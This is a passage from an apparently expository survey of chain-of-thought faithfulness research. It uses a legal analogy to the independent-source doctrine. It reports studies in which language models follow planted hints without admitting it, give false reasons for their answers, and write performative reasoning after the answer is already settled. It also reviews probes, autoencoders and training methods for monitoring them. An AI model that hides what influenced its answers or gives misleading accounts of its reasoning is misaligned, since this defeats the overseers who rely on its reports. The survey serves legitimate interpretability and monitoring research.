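In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept the warning that tests with planted cues can overstate unfaithfulness, but they argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They also concede that a text whose steps really contributed to the answer gives partial transparency, even if it is incomplete. The two groups agree that researchers should combine several tests, and disagree mainly about whether such an incomplete text counts as faithful.

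Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument on whether the answer had an independent source. The mediation results show that the written reasoning often contributes to the answer, but they also show that an unmentioned cue can work by changing that reasoning. This makes the omission more serious for a reader who plans to judge the answer by the argument.

### Harder questions make the text matter more

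Whether a model follows its written reasoning depends partly on whether it could answer without it. Jia and Mu (2026) studied this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* using Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google. They took the model's correct multi-step answers, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

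| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is flawed because the researchers had altered numbers in the arithmetic problems but statements in the others, so they ran further tests. Inserting false statements into the school arithmetic led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while altering numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format and types of alteration were the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of error.

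The size of the difference is less certain. When people checked a random sample of the labels, they found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The benchmarks stayed in the same order, with 15% for MMLU and 0% for school arithmetic. A small Llama model showed the same pattern at higher rates. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason, followed errors much less often, and its rates did not rise steadily as its accuracy fell. Jia and Mu did not test any model with more than 9 billion parameters.

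Their experiment tests only how the text affects the answer. On an easy question, a model may ignore an altered step because it has its own reliable method, which its original text may have described accurately. But on a hard question, it may depend heavily on text that a cue has already distorted. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that two larger models acknowledged cues less often on harder questions. If the same models also rely more on their written reasoning on those questions, that reasoning would influence the answer most where it is least likely to mention a cue.

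### Models trained to reason after the fact

Most of these tests lack a known right answer, because nobody can be sure how a model reached its conclusion. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, avoided this problem by building models with known faults. They chose three kinds of puzzle, such as counting business days between two dates, that a small model usually failed without written reasoning and usually solved with it. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 examples of each kind, adding the correct answer to every question. The model learned to write out a normal solution to a problem whose answer it already had.

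They trained other versions to reason in a substitution code or to write about an unrelated puzzle before giving the right answer. To tell the versions apart, they measured how the probability of the model's answer changed when they removed the reasoning, reworded it or replaced it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. The measure for removal, which they call necessity, is

necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) ÷ −(log p₁ + log p₀)

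where p₁ is the probability of the answer with the reasoning and p₀ is its probability without it. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 90% to 20%, necessity is about 0.88. If the probability stays at 90%, necessity is zero.

The necessity score fell as the first model learned to reason after the fact, so it detected the fault that Liu and colleagues had built in. The rewording test best revealed the coded reasoning, although its signal sometimes faded with more training. The test using irrelevant text best revealed the model that had learned to write about something else.

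The success with after-the-fact reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because when the researchers removed that model's reasoning, they left the correct answer in the prompt, where the model could copy it. A low score therefore shows that the model didn't need the reasoning while it could see the answer. It doesn't show that the model ignored the reasoning when it was there, since a model can know the answer and still work through the problem. In ordinary use, a low score could also mean that the question was easy. Repeating the test without the tag that gives the answer would help separate these cases. If the model can answer without reasoning only when the tag is present, it is probably copying the tag.

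A model nudged toward an answer could still pass the test. If a professor's opinion biases one sentence of the reasoning after another, removing those sentences will lower the probability of the answer, and necessity will be high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with none of their three faults may still be unfaithful. Their test is best suited to cases where the answer was available before the reasoning began. In some of those cases, researchers can predict the answer from the model's internal activity before it writes anything.

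## Can a model's internal activity show where its answer came from?

In his dissent in *Murray*, Justice Marshall wanted judges to base decisions about independence on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment", meaning facts that either side can check or discredit. The phrase comes from the majority opinion in *Nix*, where the volunteers' search supplied such facts. Marshall saw nothing comparable in *Murray*, where the court had little evidence except what the agents later said about their intentions.

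A chain of thought is also a model's account of its own conduct. Another source of evidence is the model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. Anyone who has the model and the full text of a run can recompute them, apart from tiny rounding differences. It is therefore easy to verify what the activations were, but much harder to establish what they mean.

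### What there is to read

A model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. It passes the list through a series of layers (36 in the small model Qwen3-8B), and each layer adds an amount to each number. The activations are the numbers in the list at each layer. A layer can use the lists for earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the list for the latest token determines the probability of every possible next token.

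Nobody labels these numbers during training. One list might hold traces of the topic, the grammar, a cue from the prompt and the likely answer, all spread across the same few thousand numbers. Researchers have several ways to separate these traces, which differ in the resources they need and in how much they can prove about causes. All of them require access to the model's internals, so for a closed model such as GPT-5.5, only the developer and anyone it gives access can use them.

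### Working backwards from 4

The most direct evidence of a constructed route comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, diagrams of the internal features that contributed to an output and to each other. A feature is a pattern of activation that responds to something recognisable, such as Texas. Because the model's own parts are hard to label, the researchers trained a substitute with more easily labelled parts to imitate it, and drew the graphs from the substitute.

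*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains how researchers can test such a graph. When Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed a Texas feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers then replaced that feature with one for California in the original model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the Texas feature's role, the swap should not have had this effect.

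Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a suggestion that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, in which a cosine came to 0.8 and led to the answer 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backward from the suggested 4, calculating that 4 ÷ 5 is 0.8 and then writing 0.8 as the value of the cosine.

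A reader who checked the cosine could have found that the arithmetic was spurious, but not where the 0.8 came from. The graph links the cue to a particular step in the derivation, which none of the tests on the text can do. It is similar to having a record, in *Murray*, that the agents decided to seek a warrant because they had seen the bales.

Šekrst and Geld point out that each graph takes a great deal of human work, on top of training the substitute. They also note that the features belong to the substitute and may not match anything in the original model. The Dallas test reduces the worry about a mismatch, because the researchers observed the effect of the swap in the original model's own answer, but it doesn't remove that worry. One traced calculation also shows only that a model can work backwards from a suggestion, not how often models do so.

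### Predicting a cue-driven answer

A probe is a small classifier that needs much less computation. Researchers train it on many labeled activations until it can predict the labels of new ones. Once trained, it can check a new run almost instantly.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recognise motivated runs, those in which the model switched to the cued answer. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, school science, common sense and algebra. The cue was an expert's opinion, an answer that appeared to be the model's own, or a metadata tag. They labelled the runs by comparing pairs with and without the cue. Where the cue was an opinion or a tag, they dropped every run whose reasoning contained any of the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", to leave only runs that appeared to hide the cue.

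They measured success by AUC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen motivated run than to a randomly chosen run of another kind. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect probe would reach 100%. (It is not the chance that a flagged answer really was cue-driven, which also depends on how common such answers are.)

Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted which runs would turn out to be motivated with an AUC of 65% to 82%. They also separated motivated runs from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the entire chain of thought and the cue. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for the Qwen and Gemma models and by a smaller margin for Llama. GPT-5-nano is weak by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

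In one example, Qwen answered A to a science question, then switched to B when a metadata tag indicated B. Its reasoning supported B without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano classified the answer as not motivated by the tag, while the probe scored the run 0.954 out of 1 for being motivated.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the cue had pointed to. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma. The researchers tracked probe accuracy through Qwen's reasoning on general-knowledge questions where the cue was an expert's opinion. In one middle layer, accuracy was 99% at the start, little better than chance halfway through, and 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the cue as it approaches its answer. This would fit a constructed route well, but they show the pattern for only one model, one set of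 questions and one kind of cue.

Detecting a cue in a model's internal activity is also weak evidence that the model used it. The probes could usually recover the cued option even from runs in which the model gave a different answer, so a model can represent a cue without following it.

### What the probe may have learned

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what its designer intended. Mirtaheri and Belkin use a cued prompt for every option, which creates a shortcut.

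Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 four-option questions correctly without a cue. The researchers then give it 400 cued prompts. In 100 of these, the cue names the answer the model would have given anyway, and that answer is correct in 75. In the other 300, the cue names a different answer, which is correct in 25. If the model is equally likely to switch to the cued answer in any of the 300, about 92% of its motivated answers will be wrong, compared with 25% of its aligned ones. A probe that detected only whether the final answer was wrong would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 83%.

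The figures are invented, and real models may follow correct cues more readily, which would make the shortcut less useful. But a probe may well have learned partly to recognise answers that don't fit the model's own knowledge. That would work for the wrong cues researchers usually plant but fail in cases like *Murray*, where the tainted source was right. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features their probes rely on or whether those features help cause the answer, and that models may process correct cues differently.

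A probe is also limited by its labels, which come from the paired-prompt method, so at best it predicts how that experiment would turn out. Like the experiment, it can't show which route the model took when both were available.

### Answers that exist before the argument

Other researchers have looked for the answer itself in the activations, without planting any cue. Cox and colleagues did this with five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, averaged them separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

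w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Each new answer was predicted from how closely the new activations pointed in that direction.

| Kind of question | Probe's AUC, lowest to highest of the five models | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1 point |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | No change |
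| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9 points |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | +10 points |

On the first two kinds of question, the answer was almost completely predictable before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning hardly improved accuracy. On logical deduction, the answer was much less predictable, which Cox and colleagues attribute to the model working out the answer as it writes. But less predictable answers did not always come with larger gains from reasoning. Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning on logical deduction than any other model, about 24 points, and its answers there were also the easiest to predict.

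To test whether this direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. They added multiples of w to push correct "no" answers towards "yes", and subtracted them to do the reverse. This often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction did.

The models then wrote arguments for their new answers. One model had originally said no when asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate. After steering, it wrote that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing and is generally commendable, then answered yes. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the researchers had set the conclusion by steering the model before it wrote the premise.

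Most of the steered arguments were less tidy. Of 200 that an AI judge classified, 47 had a false premise that supported the conclusion, 40 had true premises that did not support it, and 108 had false premises that did not support it either. When the judge classified them again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. So steering small models produced the persuasive kind of constructed route in about a quarter of cases, and much of the rest was plainly bad reasoning that a careful reader could reject.

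Steering is also limited as evidence about early commitment because Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer. Steering may therefore have changed some answers at the last moment without altering any earlier commitment. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, steering had almost no effect, even on the anachronism questions where the coming answer was still easy to predict. This may be because reasoning models depend more on what they write.

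### Easy and hard questions

Larger reasoning models also commit early, but mainly on easy questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- They applied a probe to the activations so far.
- They cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once.
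- They asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

If the first two methods identify the answer long before the third does, the model is still writing deliberations after its answer is settled. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

An ordinary probe that reads one token at a time performed little better than guessing. The researchers succeeded with an attention probe, which combines information from all the tokens so far and learns to give more weight to the useful ones. A probe may therefore fail because its design is too simple, even when the activations contain the information.

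On a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the rates at which the probe and the text reader improved. A gap of zero means they improved together. For R1 the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning seems to have been performative even on hard questions.

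One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right for an older version of the language. R1 then wrote in its reasoning that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

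In 215 of 522 MMLU runs, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. Per step, these runs contained fewer than half as many moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation as the others. R1 usually seems to write that it is changing its mind in runs where the answer is still undecided.

Much of the remaining text was also unnecessary for getting the right answer. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

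### Why early commitment proves so little

An answer that exists before the argument for it does not necessarily come from a tainted source. It depends on whether the answer was reached before or after the taint. In *Murray*, the government would have had a much stronger case if the agents could have shown that they had decided to seek a warrant before they broke in.

A model has processed the whole prompt, including the question and the tag, before it writes its first word of reasoning. A probe that finds B at that point therefore can't show whether B came from memory, a quick calculation or the tag. Boppana and colleagues' probes would give much the same confidence if the prompt had contained a note with the answer.

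The order in which a model reads offers a partial way around this. Activations for one token can't depend on later tokens, so if the question comes before the tag, the tag can't affect the question's activations. If a probe could already find B in them, that would be a historical fact of the kind Marshall wanted, like a dated note showing that the agents had planned to apply for a warrant. Not finding B would mean little, since the model may not work out an answer until it reaches the instruction to give one. Finding B early would support only a claim of inevitable discovery, since the model could still have copied B from the tag afterwards. The method fails if the tag comes first, as it did in Mirtaheri and Belkin's prompts.

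### Following an unmentioned suggestion

To show that a cue influenced a run, researchers need to change the activations that might carry it and see what happens. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models that judged personal disputes described online. In half of the prompts, the user added that they thought the person who posted the dispute was in the wrong but were curious what the model thought.

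The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search followed by manual checking found explicit acknowledgment of the suggestion in only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses, though this method could have missed some.

Two runs of a model usually differ in wording, which makes their activations hard to compare. Im and colleagues therefore took one finished response and gave it to the model twice, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it. At each point in the response, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token. Since the response was identical, any difference had to come from the suggestion.

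They then used activation patching, which means copying activations from one of these passes into the other at selected tokens. If this makes the model's predictions more like those in the pass the activations came from, the activations must carry some of the suggestion's influence.

The influential places were mostly line breaks and indentation within the response for Gemma, and mostly the closing question in the prompt for DeepSeek, which are not where a reader would look. Patching both kinds of place closed 16.2% of the gap between the two passes for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. In one example, removing the influence made Gemma more likely to write that it would "determine" rather than "choose" whether the author was in the wrong.

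This is better evidence of causation than a probe can give, and it agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding that an opinion can steer reasoning through many small choices of wording. More than 80% of the suggestion's effect remains unexplained, though Im and colleagues call the share they located substantial. The method also requires a version of the prompt without the suggestion, so a researcher has to know beforehand what to remove.

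### Turning activations into English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) might avoid that requirement, because it describes an activation in words without anyone specifying what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

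1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original activation.

Researchers train the two together to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. If the description leaves out too much, the reconstructor can't rebuild h accurately. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

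In one case study, a model used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return a wrong result, but it ignored the result and gave its own earlier answer. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model was relying on an answer it had already worked out, and attribution graphs confirmed this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers now commonly use NLAs to examine models before release. For example, researchers used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

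Šekrst and Geld object that the training rewards descriptions that identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it, even if they are wrong about what the activation does. For example, in the description "a metadata tag names B, and the model is relying on it", the first half may be enough to identify the activation. The second half could then be false, and the description would score about as well. The designers advise users to look for recurring themes rather than trust individual claims, and they warn that false claims about the model's own processing are hard to check.

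*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested part of this objection on one publicly released NLA, using the reconstructor to rank descriptions against the real activation. The reconstructor ranked the correct description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description that differed from the correct one in a single false claim, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is barely distinguishable from chance.

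The false claims in this test were about the content of the conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about why the model gave its answer, which are probably harder to judge. A human reader would also have to judge claims without the real activation.

### Can these tools tell whether a cue mattered?

Two other studies tested more directly whether descriptions of activations help people, or other models, work out what caused an answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with a smaller model and a proposed edit to the prompt, then asked it to estimate whether the edit would change a particular feature of the smaller model's response. They had already made each edit and run the smaller model many times, so they knew the correct answers.

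Opus made its predictions either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading activations, including an NLA. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two smaller models, and they didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

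Karvonen and colleagues did not let Opus change the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome Opus was supposed to predict. So their result is not evidence against attribution graphs or patching, where researchers do make such changes. Im and colleagues say their work shows what activation methods can add to the written reasoning.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a test closer to the running example. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one more question with the square beside a wrong option. They kept 438 cases in which the square had changed the answer from right to wrong, and 438 in which the model gave the same wrong answer with or without it. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to use an NLA's description of the activation at the last square to tell the two kinds of case apart.

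Performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of the NLA's training. Bazzani and Mossing also gave the NLA information from more layers and from earlier tokens, which improved results on most of their other tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes seem to contradict that, since they predicted exactly this kind of thing, and one of the three models tested was also an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Differences in training could explain the conflict. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the cues they later had to detect, while an NLA is trained only to rebuild activations and may drop information that doesn't help with that. Another possible explanation is that Bazzani and Mossing removed the shortcut described earlier. Every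 answer in their test is wrong, and they matched the two groups for difficulty, so a tool can't succeed by detecting that an answer is false. Training a probe on their 876 cases would be a useful next experiment. If the probe still worked, that would be much stronger evidence that probes detect a cue's influence.

Until someone does that, the evidence from probes is, as Barez and colleagues put it, coarse or correlational, and it comes mostly from multiple-choice questions in which researchers planted cues. Researchers need labelled examples of a new kind of influence both to train a probe for it and to check that the probe works. NLAs don't need labels, but their designers recommend confirming their descriptions by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works only where another method exists. A researcher who suspects that a metadata tag influenced an answer can delete the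 tag and run the model again, but if a description points to a hidden goal, there may be nothing to delete.

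## Can a model be relied on to say what influenced it?

The simplest way to find out whether a cue affected a model's answer is to ask the model. In *Murray*, the U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about how much to trust police officers' answers to this kind of question. Scalia thought that a judge could reject officers' assurances if the facts made them implausible. Marshall replied that the officers control those facts and that their testimony is "the only direct evidence of intent", so a defendant can do little but argue that the judge shouldn't believe them. He would have excluded the bales whatever the agents testified, because the same team made both searches and had taken no steps to get a warrant before the first.

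A model is in a similar position to Marshall's officers because it writes both the derivation of B and any later statement about whether the tag mattered. It may have less direct access to what influenced it than an officer, who can at least remember deciding to get a warrant. When asked a follow-up question, the model runs its usual computation on the conversation so far. It can draw on its activations for the earlier text, but it may not be able to describe them correctly.

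Scalia's check is easier to do on a model, though, because a researcher can rerun the question without the tag and see whether the result makes the model's statement implausible.

### Asking after the answer

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models exam questions that contained a hint naming a wrong answer. After each response, he asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 responses, but when asked, they confirmed noticing it in 99.4%. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. The follow-up answers don't establish this, because the hint was still in the conversation and a model could have first noticed it when answering the follow-up question.

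The models' answers about influence are less clear. Mehta counts 382 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, classifying 317 as denials and 65 as admissions. But models denied noticing a hint in only about 33 responses in the relevant conditions, so perhaps in most of the 317 they admitted noticing it but denied being influenced by it.

When models were told beforehand to look for hints, they seemed to report them in 150 of 220 questions that had none. This may be an overcount, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also appear in statements that there are no hints. In another experiment, the same instruction raised the share of responses that followed the wrong hint from 29.5% to 53.2%.

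Models also give unreliable accounts of what influenced them when the influence is written in their own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. That list nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning telling it to leave him out, either because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name or, in an extreme version, because the model hated humans. Both versions usually removed the expected item from the list, and the researchers then asked the model why it was missing.

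| Model | Gave the extreme reason | Gave the milder reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

In the other cases, the models typically offered a different explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. In one of the rare admissions, a model described the inserted sentence, so the models could still read it. All three were much more likely to disclose the respectable reason than the extreme one. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked about every list, including those that still contained the item, where there was nothing to disclose. Excluding those lists would hardly change the figures for the extreme reason, but it could raise DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% for the respectable reason to as much as about 63%.

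It is more precise to ask a model what it would have answered without part of its input. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked this of models that read both images and text, then withheld one of the two and compared the real answers with the predicted ones. The researchers tried four alternative wordings of the question on two of the models. The answers changed more than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, and less in four. The predictions also depended on the wording. When the researchers removed a remark that the same answer was to be expected if the missing input added nothing, the median predicted change on one dataset rose from 10.3% to 32.0%.

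### Training models to acknowledge cues

If models don't report cues unprompted, developers can try to train them to do so. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a small Llama model. They looked for questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer but the model hadn't acknowledged it. For each question, they took the reasoning the model had written without the cue and had Claude Sonnet 4 edit it to name the cue as the reason for the cued answer. They started from the cue-free reasoning because a cue often distorts reasoning written in its presence, as Macar and colleagues also found. They then trained the Llama model on the edited texts.

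After the model was trained on two kinds of cue, its acknowledgment rate on five other kinds rose from 8% to 43%. In a second stage, the researchers rewarded the model for giving the wrong answers that the cues named, to imitate a flawed training process. The model learned to follow the cues almost every time, and its acknowledgment rate on the five kinds rose to 94%. A model that skipped the first stage learned to follow the cues just as often but acknowledged them only about 11% of the time.

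The 94% could be misleading, because a model that wrote "I am following the hint" on every cued question would score 100%. Turpin and colleagues also measured false acknowledgments, in which the model said it had followed a cue that hadn't changed its answer. After the first stage, this happened in only about 3% of the cases where the five new kinds of cue had no effect. During the second stage, the model moved towards acknowledging a cue almost every time. These acknowledgments were usually accurate because the cues nearly always determined the answer by then, but they would be unreliable in ordinary use, where many cues have no effect.

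The trained model also sometimes reported a bias when the researchers had planted no cue. In one case, it wrote that it was biased towards one of the first options because it had considered that option before the others. This could be an invention or a correct report of a real tendency. Rerunning the question many times with that option moved to a different place in the list would help show which it was.

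### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its behaviour. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pair each question with an altered version. In most of their experiments, the original contains a cue and the altered version doesn't.
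2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question with the first model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts the first model's answer to the altered question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
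5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. The process then repeats, for up to six rounds.

The reasoning scores 1 if

g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c

and 0 otherwise. Here g is the simulator, x_o is the original question, and r_o and y_o are the model's reasoning and answer. The altered question is x_c, and y_c is the model's answer to it.

In the running example, suppose the model would have answered C without the tag. If it writes a tidy derivation of B, the simulator will predict B again and the reasoning will score 0. If it writes that the facts favour C but that it is following the tag, the simulator can predict C. The reasoning also loses points if the model would have answered B anyway but falsely attributes its answer to the tag, because the simulator will probably predict something else.

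The method worked well on cues. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed in GPT-OSS-120B. After training it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The benefit also extended to new kinds of cue. Hase and Potts summarize performance as

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

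so a model that always or never blames the cue scores zero. On six kinds of cue that the training had not included, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 35% to 70%.

Training worked much less well on cues against an option, such as a comment marking one as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as ordinary cues did, but training raised the score only from 53% to 57%. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced its answers should have done better. When the altered questions differed in more general ways, such as asking for the least instead of the most, prediction improved by only about two percentage points.

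It is also unclear what the training changed. In one example, the user thought it was acceptable for a woman to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving. GPT-OSS-120B agreed, both before and after training. Before training, it noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but justified the answer by calling the offence minor. After training, it first concluded that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The new reasoning may describe more accurately what the model had been doing all along. Or training may have taught the model something new, which is to work out its own view and then openly defer to the user. Either would help someone monitoring the trained model, but in the second case, we can learn little from its reports about how the untrained model reached its answers.

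### Steering a model towards acknowledgment

Some researchers have tried to get a model to acknowledge cues more often without training it, by steering its activations as it writes. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made their steering vector from the difference between runs that mentioned a cue and runs that didn't.

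Steering worked reliably for only the largest of the three models tested, Gemma 3 12B. On MMLU exam questions that included a Stanford professor's opinion, steering raised the share of runs that mentioned the opinion from 62% to 89%. On harder science questions with four kinds of cue, it raised the share that mentioned the cue by about 7 percentage points. Steering vectors made from one kind of cue worked about as well on other kinds, and steering hardly changed how often the model chose the answer the cue suggested.

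Nguyen and colleagues count any mention of the cue as an acknowledgment and recognise that a mention may not report a cause. Their figures for the MMLU questions allow a rough check:

| | Mentioned the professor, unsteered | Mentioned the professor, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that gave the professor's answer | 69% | 95% |
| Runs that gave another answer | about 59% | about 86% |

Steering raised both rates by about the same amount, so it seems mostly to have made the model more likely to mention the professor. If steering had helped the model report causes, the first rate should have risen much more than the second. Mentioning the professor in the second kind of run isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model may have been explaining why it disagreed.

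### Does the model report causes or just mention cues?

To tell these apart, researchers need cases where the answer matches the cue but would have been the same without it. In the running example, a model that has only learned to mention tags will cite the tag as the reason for all 80 of its cued Bs, including the 30 it would have given anyway.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test. They included a user's suggestion with each question and told the model to end its answer with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as having mattered if the model had first given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as not having mattered if the model had not followed it in the first place, or gave the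 same answer in at least three reruns. They dropped cases where the model gave the suggested answer in exactly two reruns.

Labels based on four reruns are rough. The model in the running example answers B 30% of the time without the tag, so this rule would count the tag as having mattered for about 65% of the cued B answers, count it as not having mattered for about 8%, and drop the rest.

Nine of the 11 leading models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had mattered. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, named it more often, both when it had mattered and when it hadn't. Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on their own responses, changing only the last line to match the results of the reruns.

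| Model | Named the suggestion when it mattered | Named it when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with shuffled labels | 22% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with correct labels | 86% | 14% |

(The GPT models answered a larger set of questions than the Qwen models.)

The model with shuffled labels was trained on the same kinds of closing line, but attached to the wrong examples. It learned to write them without learning when they were true, so the good result in the last row depends on the correct labels. The researchers also trained a version to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, much as Turpin and colleagues had done. In its reasoning, this version acknowledged 80% of the suggestions that had mattered, but it acknowledged none in the final line, which is the part a user would read.

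The last row still makes the task look easier than it is, because it includes answers that contradicted the suggestion, where "none" is obviously right. When the answer agreed with the suggestion, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 77% accuracy across the two kinds of case, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model were right 77% of the time about both kinds of cued B in the running example, it would write "none" for about 23 of the 30 that didn't need the tag and about 12 of the 50 that did. About a third of its "none" answers would therefore be wrong.

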